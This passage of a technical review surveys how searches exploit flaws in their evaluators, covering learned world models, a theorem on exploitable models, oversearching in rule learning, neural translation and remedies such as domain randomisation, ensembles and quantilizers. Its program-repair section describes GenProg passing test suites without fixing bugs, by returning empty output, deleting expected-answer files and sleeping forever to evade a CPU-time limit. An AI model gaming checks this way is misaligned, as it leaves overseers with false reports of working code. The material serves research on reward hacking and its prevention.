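Guei and colleagues looked for this difference inside the model by training another network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the stones were in the right places for the first few predicted steps and became blurred after about 20. In Breakout, the ball was missing even before the model had predicted any steps. In Ms. Pacman, the ghosts and Pacman were blurred from the start. If the model doesn't represent the ball, a planner can hardly learn to return it, but the hidden state may contain information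 that the pictures don't show.

Model errors also did less damage in board games. In Go, some of the predicted values were too high and others too low, so averaging over many steps removed much of the error. In Gomoku, the search often continued past the end of the game, especially at large budgets. In one example, White completed a row of five after Black had won, but the model still valued the position as a win for Black. On average, the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

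The same number of simulations also reaches further ahead in some games than in others. Guei and colleagues found that in Go and Gomoku, the search tree averaged about 15 steps deep with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000. In the Atari game Pong, the search reached 15 steps with only 50 simulations and 30 with a little over 400. An Atari search therefore needs far fewer simulations than a Go search to go well beyond the five steps for which the model was trained.

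Hamrick and colleagues provide some evidence that the learned model limited the search in Ms. Pacman. With the real simulator, 625 simulations more than doubled the score, which did not happen with the learned model. However, the real simulator also gave the search hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible, so some of the gain came from knowledge that no player could have.

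### When a shorter horizon is better

If errors grow along a plan, a planner with a poor model may do better by looking fewer steps ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They used a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, to control how far ahead the planner looked. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, and 1/(1 − γ) is called the effective horizon. It is about 3 steps when γ = 0.7 and 20 steps when γ = 0.95.

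Suppose a robot can collect one point per step by staying where it is, or walk for ten steps to a place where its model predicts a single reward of 50 points. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying is worth 20 points and walking is worth 50 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 30, so the robot walks. With γ = 0.7, staying is worth 3.3 points and walking only 1.4, so it stays. The lower discount factor saves the robot a wasted trip if the predicted reward is a mistake based on two or three faulty observations, but makes it miss the larger reward if the prediction is right.

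Jiang and colleagues compared the problem to overfitting, in which a model with too many adjustable parts fits chance features of its data. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. If γ = 0, the best policy takes the largest immediate reward in every state, so errors in predicting the next state can't change it. As γ rises, more policies could be the best one, depending on what the model predicts, and the planner has more ways to be misled by chance features of the data. A planner may therefore do better with a smaller γ than the one its designers will use to judge it. With more data, the model improves and a longer horizon becomes worthwhile.

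This result concerns how far ahead the planner looks, not how many plans it compares. In MCTS, a larger budget usually increases both, but a planner that samples action sequences of a fixed length can compare more of them without looking further ahead.

### Can any imperfect model be safe?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of model exploitation. Take a task with a fixed reward, and let J(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average in the real world, and J′(π) the total that the learned model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

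J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π)

A model is exploitable in this sense if one policy performs better in reality but another scores higher in the model. A model that overestimates every policy by the same amount is therefore not exploitable.

The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every policy that differs from it only slightly in how often it takes each action. On such a set, a model either ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality or reverses at least one pair, unless all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality. The same holds for the set of all policies within some small distance of the best possible reward, so leaving out poor policies doesn't avoid the problem.

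The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the real reward but lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the set, the real and predicted rewards always rise and fall together, and a further argument shows that they rank all the policies identically.

The theorem extends earlier work by Skalse and colleagues on reward hacking, in which the predictions are right but the reward function is wrong. For every exploitable model, there is a wrong reward function that would reverse the ranking of the same two policies in the real world. But some wrong reward functions reverse rankings that no wrong model could. Suppose a machine has two buttons, the reward depends only on which button an agent presses, and each policy sticks to one button. A wrong reward function could reverse the ranking of the policies,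 but a wrong prediction of the machine's next state could not, because the state has no effect on the reward.

Errors in a reward function and errors in a learned model also differ mathematically. Doubling every reward doubles the value of each policy, but changing one predicted transition can affect where the agent goes at every later step. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite list of policies, there is nearly always a wrong reward function that ranks the policies differently from the right one without reversing any pair, for example by treating two unequal policies as tied. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that learned models have no such guarantee. However, its counterexample uses three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no model error could mislead a planner choosing among them.

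The main theorem is also weaker than the paper's title may suggest. It proves that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the two may be almost equally good, and a planner may never compare them. The theorem does not cover the search budget.

### A safe horizon

To exclude trivial reversals, the paper calls a model ε-exploitable only if reality favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. It then proves that this can't happen if the effective horizon is no longer than

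H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

where every step's reward is between 0 and 1, and δ is the model's largest error for any state and action. An error of 0.01 means that the model puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. If the planner's effective horizon is at most 11 steps, one policy can never score more than one point higher than another in the model and more than one point lower in reality.

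A simple machine shows why the limit can't be any longer. It gives one point per step until it breaks, and then nothing. Button A is safe and button B has a 1% chance of breaking the machine each time it is pressed, but the model swaps the two. At an effective horizon of 11, always pressing A is worth 11 points and always pressing B is worth 11/1.1, or 10. The model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B. Each prediction is off by exactly one point, and the error would be larger with any longer horizon.

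For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so the safe horizon grows slowly as the model improves. Reducing the largest error from 1% to 0.1% extends the horizon only from 11 steps to about 33. An effective horizon of 100 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.99, requires a largest error of about 0.01%.

The theorem holds for every possible set of policies, so its guarantee applies to a planner with any search budget. This generality also makes the guarantee conservative. In two examples with three states and an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, but the theorem could rule out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52 points.

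It is also hard to apply to a robot. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and δ is the worst error for any state and action, not the average. A model that is perfect except that it lets a ball pass through a cup has δ = 1, since it puts all the probability on the wrong next state. For ε = 1, its safe horizon is two steps. Engineers can measure a model's errors on recorded data, but the worst errors are likely to be in situations the data don't cover.

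Planners can still do well over horizons that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little model exploitation when planning over short horizons. In the experiments by Lutter and colleagues, most learned models supported plans of 19 to 125 steps with little loss of reward. Their planner also replanned often, which limited how much errors compounded.

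## Does more search hurt when the evaluator is a data set, a test suite or a translation model?

Some search systems use no simulator. Rule-learning programs score rules on recorded cases, repair programs score patches on a test suite, and translation programs score sentences by the probability a neural network gives them. In rule learning and translation, researchers varied the amount of search and checked the results against a separate standard. In program repair, they mostly counted how often patches that passed every test were still wrong.

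### Rules that fit the data by luck

A rule learner looks for if-then rules in a table of past cases, such as "if a car is a diesel and over ten years old, it will fail its inspection". A greedy search starts with a rule that covers every case and repeatedly adds the condition that most improves the score. Beam search keeps several of the best rules at each step, and the beam size is the number it keeps. Exhaustive search considers every combination of conditions.

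A wider search finds rules that score higher on the recorded cases, but Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995), in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, found that it made predictions less accurate on many of the real-world data sets they tried, an effect called oversearching. They thought it especially relevant to newer methods that skip only rules that cannot be the best, since these methods return the same rules as an exhaustive search.

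The usual explanation is that the learner compares many candidates and keeps the one that scores best. Suppose half the cars in a data set failed their inspection, and a worthless rule predicts failure for five cars. The chance that all five failed is 1 in 32. If the search tries ten such rules, each covering different cars, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 27%. With 100 rules, it is 96%. The search would choose a worthless rule with a perfect record over a useful rule that is right 90% of the time, even though the worthless rule will be right only half the time on new cars.

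This is the optimizer's curse with a data set as the evaluator. Statisticians deal with it by demanding stronger evidence when there are more candidates. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of candidates. If a search tries 1,000 rules and its designers accept a 1% chance of a false alarm overall, each rule's record must have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising by luck. A perfect record on five cars is then far too weak, and a rule would need a perfect record on 17.

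Quinlan and Cameron-Jones instead adjusted the budget. Their layered search starts with a greedy search and widens it in each round until it meets a stopping criterion. It often produced more accurate rules than greedy search or a moderately wide beam search, so some widening was useful as long as the search stopped at the right point.

### Why the scoring formula matters

Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, point out that the earlier study used only one scoring formula and no true exhaustive search. They tested nine formulas on 22 public data sets, using both exhaustive search and beam sizes from one rule upwards. They measured accuracy on cases the learner had not seen.

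The formulas differ in how much they discount results from small samples. If a rule is right about p of the cases it covers and wrong about n, its precision is p/(p + n). A rule that is right three times out of three has a precision of 1, higher than the 0.95 of a rule that is right 95 times out of 100. The m-estimate in effect adds about 22 imaginary cases to those the rule covers, with the same mix of outcomes as the whole data set. If that mix is half and half, the two rules score 0.56 and 0.87, so the second rule ranks higher.

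With more search, precision gave more accurate rules, as did another simple formula, the odds ratio. The more complex formulas, including the m-estimate, gave less accurate rules with more search. Lucky small samples don't seem to be the whole explanation, since they should make precision do much worse in a wider search.

The changes were small. Accuracy with the odds ratio rose but stayed between 77% and 78.8%. Accuracy with the relative cost measure, one of the complex formulas, fell but stayed between 80.4% and 81.6%, so this measure was still more accurate than the odds ratio at every budget.

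Janssen and Fürnkranz found that formulas that work well in greedy search usually don't benefit from a wider search. In a greedy search, the formula has to estimate whether an unfinished rule could become a good one after more conditions are added, while in an exhaustive search it only has to rate finished rules. A formula that does the first well may do the second badly, so they recommend using a separate formula for each kind of search.

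More search was also safer when the learner could use only one rule per class. Exhaustive search improved accuracy for eight of the nine formulas. Among the published examples, the precision formula gained the most, rising from 64.7% to 68.6%. A full set of rules may be more vulnerable because this kind of learner removes the cases each rule covers before looking for the next, so later rules are based on fewer cases.

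The data sets were small or medium-sized and had only categorical features, because exhaustive search couldn't handle larger sets or numeric features. Rules usually cover more cases in larger data sets, so they are less likely to look accurate by luck. These results therefore probably overstate the problem for learners with plenty of data.

### Repairs that satisfy the tests

GenProg is the program repair system whose false perfect scores appeared after several generations. It starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It then evolves variants by deleting, copying and moving pieces of code. A variant's fitness depends on how many tests it passes, and the search succeeds when a variant passes them all.

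Lehman and colleagues describe three ways in which GenProg passed tests without repairing the program. In one case, the program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked that its output was in order. GenProg made it always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

In another case, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted those files. With the files missing, the comparison gave every variant in the population a perfect score, which explains why the false scores appeared so suddenly.

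The third exploit got past a limit on processor time, which the researchers had set to stop programs that ran forever. GenProg produced programs that slept forever instead, using no processor time.

Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives another example from GenProg's early development. A web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as completed forms. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used POST, so GenProg removed POST handling. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a test.

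### How many repairs were correct?

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches and those of two related systems, AE and RSRepair, which searches at random. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch removed the defect.

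| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 | 3 |

GenProg accepted all 414 patches, but 304 of them gave wrong output on the tests' own inputs. Most of the tests for libtiff, an image-processing library, checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was written in PHP and ran on the patched version. If a patch made the script crash, GenProg counted the test as passed.

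Another 105 patches gave the right output for every test input but were wrong, and Qi and colleagues wrote new tests that exposed them. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, for instance by deleting a block of code or making a function return early. In libtiff, such patches removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

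Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added their new tests and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced wrong patches. The new runs produced 13 patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg produced no patches. Better tests had led to a good repair of Weimer's web server, but here they only stopped GenProg from returning wrong patches.

One reason may be that GenProg could rarely have built a correct patch. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were in GenProg's. The fitness function also gave little guidance. Most of the bugs caused only one test to fail, so a partial repair scored no higher than the original program.

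Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to show how easy the tests were to satisfy. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the older systems. It had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches to choose from for each of the 27. Exploits were therefore common enough for a small search to find them, unlike the one-in-10,000 bug in the earlier example.

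None of these experiments compared search budgets, so they don't show whether longer searches produced a larger share of wrong patches. GenProg accepts the first program that passes every test, so the result depends on whether correct or wrong passing patches are easier to reach. If wrong ones are far more common, a patch found with even a small budget is likely to be wrong.

Some deletions are harmless. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's developers describe a patch for OpenLDAP, a directory server, that removed a faulty loop and so limited a request's numerical tag to 127. The server defines only 30 tags, so the limit made no practical difference. They accept that tests are only a partial specification, and say that overfitting, in which a patch passes the tests but fails elsewhere, has become a major topic in their field. Tests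 are still the usual way to judge repairs, including those written by machine-learning systems.

### The most probable translation

Given a sentence to translate, a neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in the translation. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including a marker that ends it. The system searches for the translation that maximises this product, which is the proxy score.

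With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are too many possible translations to list, so most systems of this kind use beam search. At each step, the program extends every unfinished translation in the beam by every possible token and keeps the most probable results. A finished translation stays in the beam as long as it remains among the most probable. The search ends when the most probable translation in the beam is finished.

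Beam search can miss the most probable translation (a search error) or find one to which the model assigns too high a probability (a model error). *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) separates the two with an exact search. Adding a token never raises a translation's probability, so the search can safely abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. It found the model's most probable translation for all 2,169 sentences of an English-German test set.

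The table compares exact search with beam search at a beam size of ten and with greedy search, which keeps only one translation at each step. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

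For just over half the sentences, the model's most probable translation contained no words. Ordinary beam search had worked well only because it failed to find these empty translations.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to ending the translation immediately. A good translation with 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of about 1 in 1,250, so the empty translation is more probable. With ten tokens, the good translation would be 28 times as probable as the empty one. This problem is therefore more likely with long sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the model's most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

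Suppose that 50 possible first tokens are more probable than ending immediately. A beam of ten discards the empty translation at the first step. A beam of 100 keeps it, and the longer translations become less probable as they grow, until the empty translation is the most probable one in the beam and the search returns it.

Beam search showed a milder form of this decline. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, reports that BLEU on English-German translation peaked at a beam size of ten and then fell as the translations became too short. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of ten but still had search errors on 53.6% of sentences.

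Banning the empty translation did not remove the main fault, a bias towards short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were still less than half its length. With a stronger model, the empty translation was the top choice less often, for 25.8% of sentences.

They then tested whether exact search was harmful when length was controlled. These tests took longer, so they ran them on just under half of the sentences, on which a beam of ten scored 37.0. Exact search scored 27.2 without length control, 37.0 when limited to translations of the same length as the beam's, and 37.9 when given the length of the human translation. More search therefore did no harm once the short translations were excluded, although in practice the right length isn't known in advance.

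A common remedy is to divide the logarithm of a translation's probability by the translation's length. With this correction, exact search scored 36.4 and a beam of ten scored 36.3. The correction removed nearly all the damage from searching further, but both scores were below the uncorrected beam's 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the correction doesn't repair the model itself.

These experiments varied the budget and located the error more precisely than most work on simulators has. However, BLEU compares wording and measures quality only roughly, so small differences in score may not matter to a reader. Exact search also finds only the model's single most probable translation. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) therefore introduced an exact method that finds several of the most probable translations, to test whether those ranked below the first are also bad.

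The best beam size depends on both the errors in the score and the computing time available. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, 2026) reports a similar dependence when language models search over reasoning steps.

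## What has kept search from exploiting flaws, and at what cost?

A designer who expects a search to exploit errors can improve the evaluator, restrict which candidates the search may return, or search less. Improving the evaluator is the most attractive option because it can remove exploits without removing good solutions, but it has rarely removed every exploit.

### Fixing flaws as they appear

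The usual response to an exploit is to find and fix the flaw, then run the search again, and sometimes this is enough. Before releasing NERO, for example, its developers fixed a bug that let robots wiggle up walls.

The search for new arrangements of carbon atoms went worse, because it broke another physical law after the physicists had corrected their energy model. Each correction removes one error, and the search then returns whatever scores best under the errors that remain. The physicists could see that one result was wrong because atoms can't all be at the same point, but they might have published a result that relied on a subtler error.

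Fixing flaws still helps if the remaining ones are rarer. In the earlier example, making the simulator bug 100 times rarer raised the best search budget from about 300 candidates to about 20,000. Fixing common bugs therefore makes a larger search worthwhile, but the designer can't tell how much larger without knowing how rare the remaining bugs are.

A fix lasts longer if it removes the cause of many exploits. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, for instance, kept getting past his separate test until he measured their copying rates in the main environment instead.

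### Noise and minimal simulations

Nobody can list every error in a robot simulator, so roboticists have looked for ways to make the errors harder to exploit. Muratore and colleagues note that early researchers recommended simple simulators with random noise in the sensors and motors, so that controllers would not depend on small details.

Suppose a simulated robot with perfect sensors learns to drive through a gap one millimetre wider than its body. If the simulator then adds a centimetre of random error to the sensor readings, the robot hits the wall in most trials, and a controller that takes a wider route scores better.

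In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulators with different amounts of noise, then tested them on the real robot. Simulated and real behaviour matched very well when the simulator had a realistic amount of noise.

Jakobi later developed minimal simulations, which model only the few features that the task requires. Everything else varies at random from trial to trial, so a controller that relies on it does badly in some trials. The designer has to decide in advance which features matter, and the search can't find a solution that depends on any others. Thompson's evolved circuit, which seems to have used weak electromagnetic effects between its parts, could hardly have evolved in a minimal simulation.

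### Training on many simulators

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the physics. Engineers train a controller on many versions of a simulator, each with different physical values, so a trick that works only at one exact level of friction earns little reward on average.

Using more versions reduces the simulation optimization bias, but engineers still have to decide how many are enough. Muratore and colleagues developed an algorithm called SPOTA to answer this:

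1. Draw a set of simulator versions at random and train a controller on them. This controller is the candidate.
2. Draw a new set of versions and train a second controller on it, starting from a copy of the candidate. This controller is a reference. Repeat with further sets to get several references.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the versions that the reference trained on, with the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. Record how many points the candidate loses by.
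4. Calculate a cautious upper limit on the average loss. If it is no higher than a threshold that the engineers chose, stop and use the candidate. Otherwise, go back to the first step with more versions.

Each reference has an advantage because it trained on the simulator versions used for the comparison. If the reference beats the candidate by only a little, the candidate probably doesn't depend on peculiarities of the versions it trained on. When the candidate wins because the reference's training went badly, SPOTA looks for another reference that does better on that version and, if there is none, counts the difference as zero.

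SPOTA calculates the upper limit by drawing many random samples from the recorded losses and averaging each sample. It then doubles the overall average loss and subtracts a low percentile of the sample averages. If the overall average is 40 points and the 5th percentile is 34, the limit is 2 × 40 − 34, or 46 points.

Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two real machines after training only in simulation. In the ball-balancer, two motors tilt a plate to bring a ball to its centre. In the cart-pole, a motor drives a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. They also tested controllers trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values, and controllers from EPOpt, a randomisation method that concentrates on the simulator versions where a controller does worst.

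The single-simulator controllers solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only two ball-balancer trials and no cart-pole trials. The controllers from SPOTA and EPOpt succeeded in most cases. Because EPOpt succeeded without SPOTA's stopping rule, these results are better evidence for randomisation than for the rule.

SPOTA's limit also applies only to machines that resemble a random draw from the simulator versions. Every controller had more trouble moving from simulation to reality on the cart-pole, which Muratore and colleagues attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. The check also takes a lot of extra training. If SPOTA trains nine references, each on as many versions as the candidate, 90% of the training goes into controllers that nobody will use.

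### Too much randomisation

Widening the range of simulator versions makes it more likely to include the real robot, but can make the task too hard to learn. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's sideways position. The arm learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 centimetres, but with larger deviations, up to 10 centimetres, it learned only to reach the handle. When they varied the position in all three directions, the arm did not learn even to reach the handle at any standard deviation above 2 centimetres.

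In another task, the arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole. A wide range of settings produced many versions of the task that no controller could solve, because the peg was too big for the hole or the rope was too short. Very wide ranges could also make the physics simulation break down, which adds new errors to the evaluator.

Chebotar and colleagues therefore started with a narrow range of simulator settings and adjusted it to better match the real robot. Their method, SimOpt, trains a controller in simulation and runs it three times on the real robot. It then looks for settings under which the same controller produces similar movements in simulation, shifts the range towards them and trains again. Each shift is small, because a few runs of one controller reveal little about how a very different controller would behave.

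Before any adjustment, the real robot missed the hole with the peg. After two rounds of adjustment, which required only six real runs, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. In the drawer task, it succeeded in all 20 trials after one round.

### Averaging several learned models

Engineers can also train an ensemble, which is a set of several versions of a learned model. Lutter and colleagues trained neural networks on the same recordings, but gave each one different starting weights and a different order of examples. The planner ran each plan through every network and averaged the predicted rewards.

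Suppose a plan is worth nothing, but one of five networks predicts a reward of 100 for it while the others predict zero. The average prediction is 20, so the planner chooses a sound plan worth 30 instead, if it has one. If all five networks make the same mistake, the average is 100 and the ensemble gives no protection.

In the ball-and-cup task, combining networks that each predict a single outcome into an ensemble doubled the reward. In most other tasks, using an ensemble raised the reward by up to 20%. Using more than five networks added little. However, planners that used ensembles still produced the plans that sent a ball through the cup or left a humanoid floating in mid-air. Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation. A likely reason is that the networks learn from the same recordings and so have the same gaps.

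An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation as a single network. The experiments don't show whether an ensemble would still be better if both had the same amount of computation.

Lutter and colleagues also added noise to the networks' training inputs. This addresses the problem of impossible states, such as a sine and cosine that match no angle, because a network trained on slightly wrong inputs learns to predict a return to possible ones. Without this noise, planning with networks that predict a range of outcomes failed in the ball-and-cup task. But too much noise sharply reduced the reward.

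### Penalising uncertain predictions

The networks in an ensemble tend to disagree most where they have little data, so a planner can treat disagreement as a warning. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes several methods that do this. MOPO subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the predicted reward. MOReL ends a simulated run when the uncertainty passes a threshold, which confines planning to familiar situations.

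Such pessimism can also lead a planner to reject good plans, since an unfamiliar plan may exploit a flaw or may simply be a good plan that is new. The planner also can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

*COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) combines the penalty with a way to learn more about uncertain plans. It alternates between training a controller inside a learned model and collecting new data in the real environment. It subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each plan's predicted reward during training, and adds a multiple when collecting data.

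Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 100 and an uncertainty of 30, while plan B has a predicted reward of 80 and an uncertainty of 5. For some tasks, COPlanner subtracted twice the uncertainty from the reward during training in the model, and added the uncertainty to the reward when collecting data. In training, A scores 100 − 60 = 40 and B scores 80 − 10 = 70, so the system chooses B. In data collection, A scores 130 and B scores 85, so it tries A. The new data will help to correct the model if A was an exploit, or provide evidence that A works if it was a discovery.

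Adding COPlanner to an existing method called MBPO raised average performance by 16.9% on one set of control tasks and 32.8% on another. In a walking task, the combined system reached a score of 700 after about 60,000 steps in the real environment, compared with 100,000 for MBPO alone. The "real" environments were themselves simulators, so a risky plan couldn't damage anything.

Wang and colleagues also tested the penalty and the bonus separately on four tasks. The bonus alone substantially improved the results in every task. The penalty alone helped less and could make the system too cautious in the harder tasks. In one task with rare rewards, one run failed to learn a useful controller. Using both gave the best results, which suggests that avoiding uncertain plans works better if the system also investigates them.

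### The limits of real data

Collecting data where the model is wrong addresses the cause of exploitation most directly, but it can be expensive or dangerous. For example, an engineer can't safely send out a hundred cars to learn how a car behaves just before a crash.

A lot of ordinary data doesn't solve the problem either. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes robot arms that gathered data without supervision by handling hundreds of objects. A neural network learned to predict what the camera would show after each action, and a planner used these predictions to move objects and fold clothes. The planner still exploited errors in the model and the reward function, which made the robots' performance inconsistent.

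### Asking which prediction is realistic

People can often spot an impossible event without being able to demonstrate the correct one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use such judgements to repair a learned model. They show a judge two predicted events, ask which is more physically realistic, and train the model to make the chosen event more probable.

Suppose a maze model gives a probability of 0.6 to a robot passing through a wall and 0.2 to it stopping there. From these numbers, the method calculates a 25% chance that the judge will choose stopping (0.2/(0.2 + 0.6)). When the judge chooses stopping, training adjusts the model to raise that percentage. The wording of the question matters because a judge asked which robot does better at the task might choose the one that passes through the wall.

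Each answer carries so little information that a model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match what it could learn from 1,000 recorded events. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and uses most of its questions on situations where the networks in an ensemble disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions covered all situations equally. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while asking about all situations equally made it worse.

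These experiments used a program that knew the correct result, instead of human judges, to answer every question. The program made no errors, whereas people sometimes would. The tests also measured only how accurate the model's predictions were, not whether a planner could still exploit them. At 97.2% accuracy, about one prediction in 36 is wrong, and a planner may need only one error to exploit, such as a predicted gap in a wall that has none.

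### Restricting the plans

Designers can restrict the plans a search may choose instead of repairing the model. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested three restrictions. One was the lower discount factor that Jiang and colleagues had studied, which gives less weight to distant rewards.

Another restriction required the planner to find the policy that would do best if, with some fixed probability, a random action replaced the one it chose. This makes the planner less likely to choose a plan that depends on a precise sequence of false predictions, since one random action can spoil it.

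Both restrictions were tested on small random problems with ten states, using models built from 5 to 50 short recordings. In each case, a moderate restriction gave the best results on the real problem. With more recordings, the model was more accurate and the best restriction was weaker.

The third restriction limited the size of the policy's neural network. Arumugam and colleagues trained a model of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, and then trained policies inside the model. They varied the network's hidden layer from 1 unit to 2,000. As the layer grew, the score in the model kept rising, but the score in the real game fell once the layer had more than about 250 units. A larger network can represent more policies, including more that work only because of the model's errors.

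### Why restrictions remove good solutions too

Arumugam and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from planning with a wrong model when the planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies:

loss ≤ (best possible value − best value in the set) + 2 × largest model error in the set

The loss is the best possible policy's real-world return minus the chosen policy's. The term in brackets is the part of that loss caused by the restriction. The factor of 2 arises because the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best policy in the set.

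Suppose the best possible policy is worth 100 points. A designer considers three sets of policies, each containing the one before:

| Set of policies | Best real value in the set | Largest model error | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 1 | 40 + 2 = 42 |
| Medium | 90 | 3 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
| Large | 98 | 20 | 2 + 40 = 42 |

Adding policies to a set never makes its best policy worse or reduces the largest model error. In this example, the medium set has the best worst-case guarantee, but the large set might still do better in practice.

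A restriction can't separate exploits from good solutions unless its designer already knows how they differ. For instance, requiring a six-legged robot to keep at least one foot on the ground would exclude many simulator tricks, but also the valid gait in which the robot walks on its elbows. Arumugam and colleagues suggest restricting policies less in situations where the model is more accurate, which would exclude fewer good solutions if the designer could identify those situations.

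### Searching less

Planners can also limit how far ahead they simulate. Wang and colleagues describe branched rollouts, which start short simulated runs from many recorded real states. Errors then compound over only a few steps, but the planner can't evaluate strategies whose benefits take longer to appear.

A planner that looks twice as far ahead needs a model with a quarter of the error to keep the same safety guarantee, according to a simplified version of the safe-horizon theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

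Trying fewer candidates lowers the expected true score even when the search never finds an exploit. In the earlier example, a search of 10,000 candidates without the bug had an expected true score of 2.72, compared with about 2.0 for a search of 300. Designers also can't rely on the proxy score to choose the budget. They can test candidates from several budgets in reality, but only if they have the resources for the tests and can tolerate the failures.

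### Quantilizers

Choosing the winner less strictly can also limit exploitation. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the best-scoring fraction of candidates instead of the single best. The designer picks a base distribution, a source of usually acceptable candidates, such as the actions people normally take. A quantilizer with q = 1% ranks candidates from this source by proxy score and picks one at random from the top 1%.

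If a quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a proxy score, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of sampling from the whole base distribution. This bound applies to any harm that the proxy score leaves out, provided the harm is never negative. It holds because discarding all but the top 1%, for example, makes any remaining candidate at most 100 times as likely as before.

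Take the earlier example again, in which one candidate in 10,000 triggers the simulator bug and has a true score of −5.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of choosing the bug | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.24 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.82 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.66 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −5.00 |

With q = 1%, the quantilizer does about as well as an ordinary search with the best budget, and extra candidates don't make its results worse. An ordinary search of 10,000 candidates returns the bug 63% of the time, while choosing at random from the top 100 returns it about 1% of the time. Ranking a million candidates and choosing at random from the top 10,000 carries the same 1% risk.

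A quantilizer limits discoveries as much as it limits exploits. If only one candidate in a million is a brilliant design, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning it, however high its score.

The guarantee also depends on a safe base distribution. If 5% of its candidates are disastrous, they could fill the top 1%, and the quantilizer would always choose one of them. Even a small risk adds up over repeated use. A quantilizer with a 1% chance of choosing the bug each time has a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in 100 independent decisions.

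## Does inference-time search with language models get worse as the budget grows?

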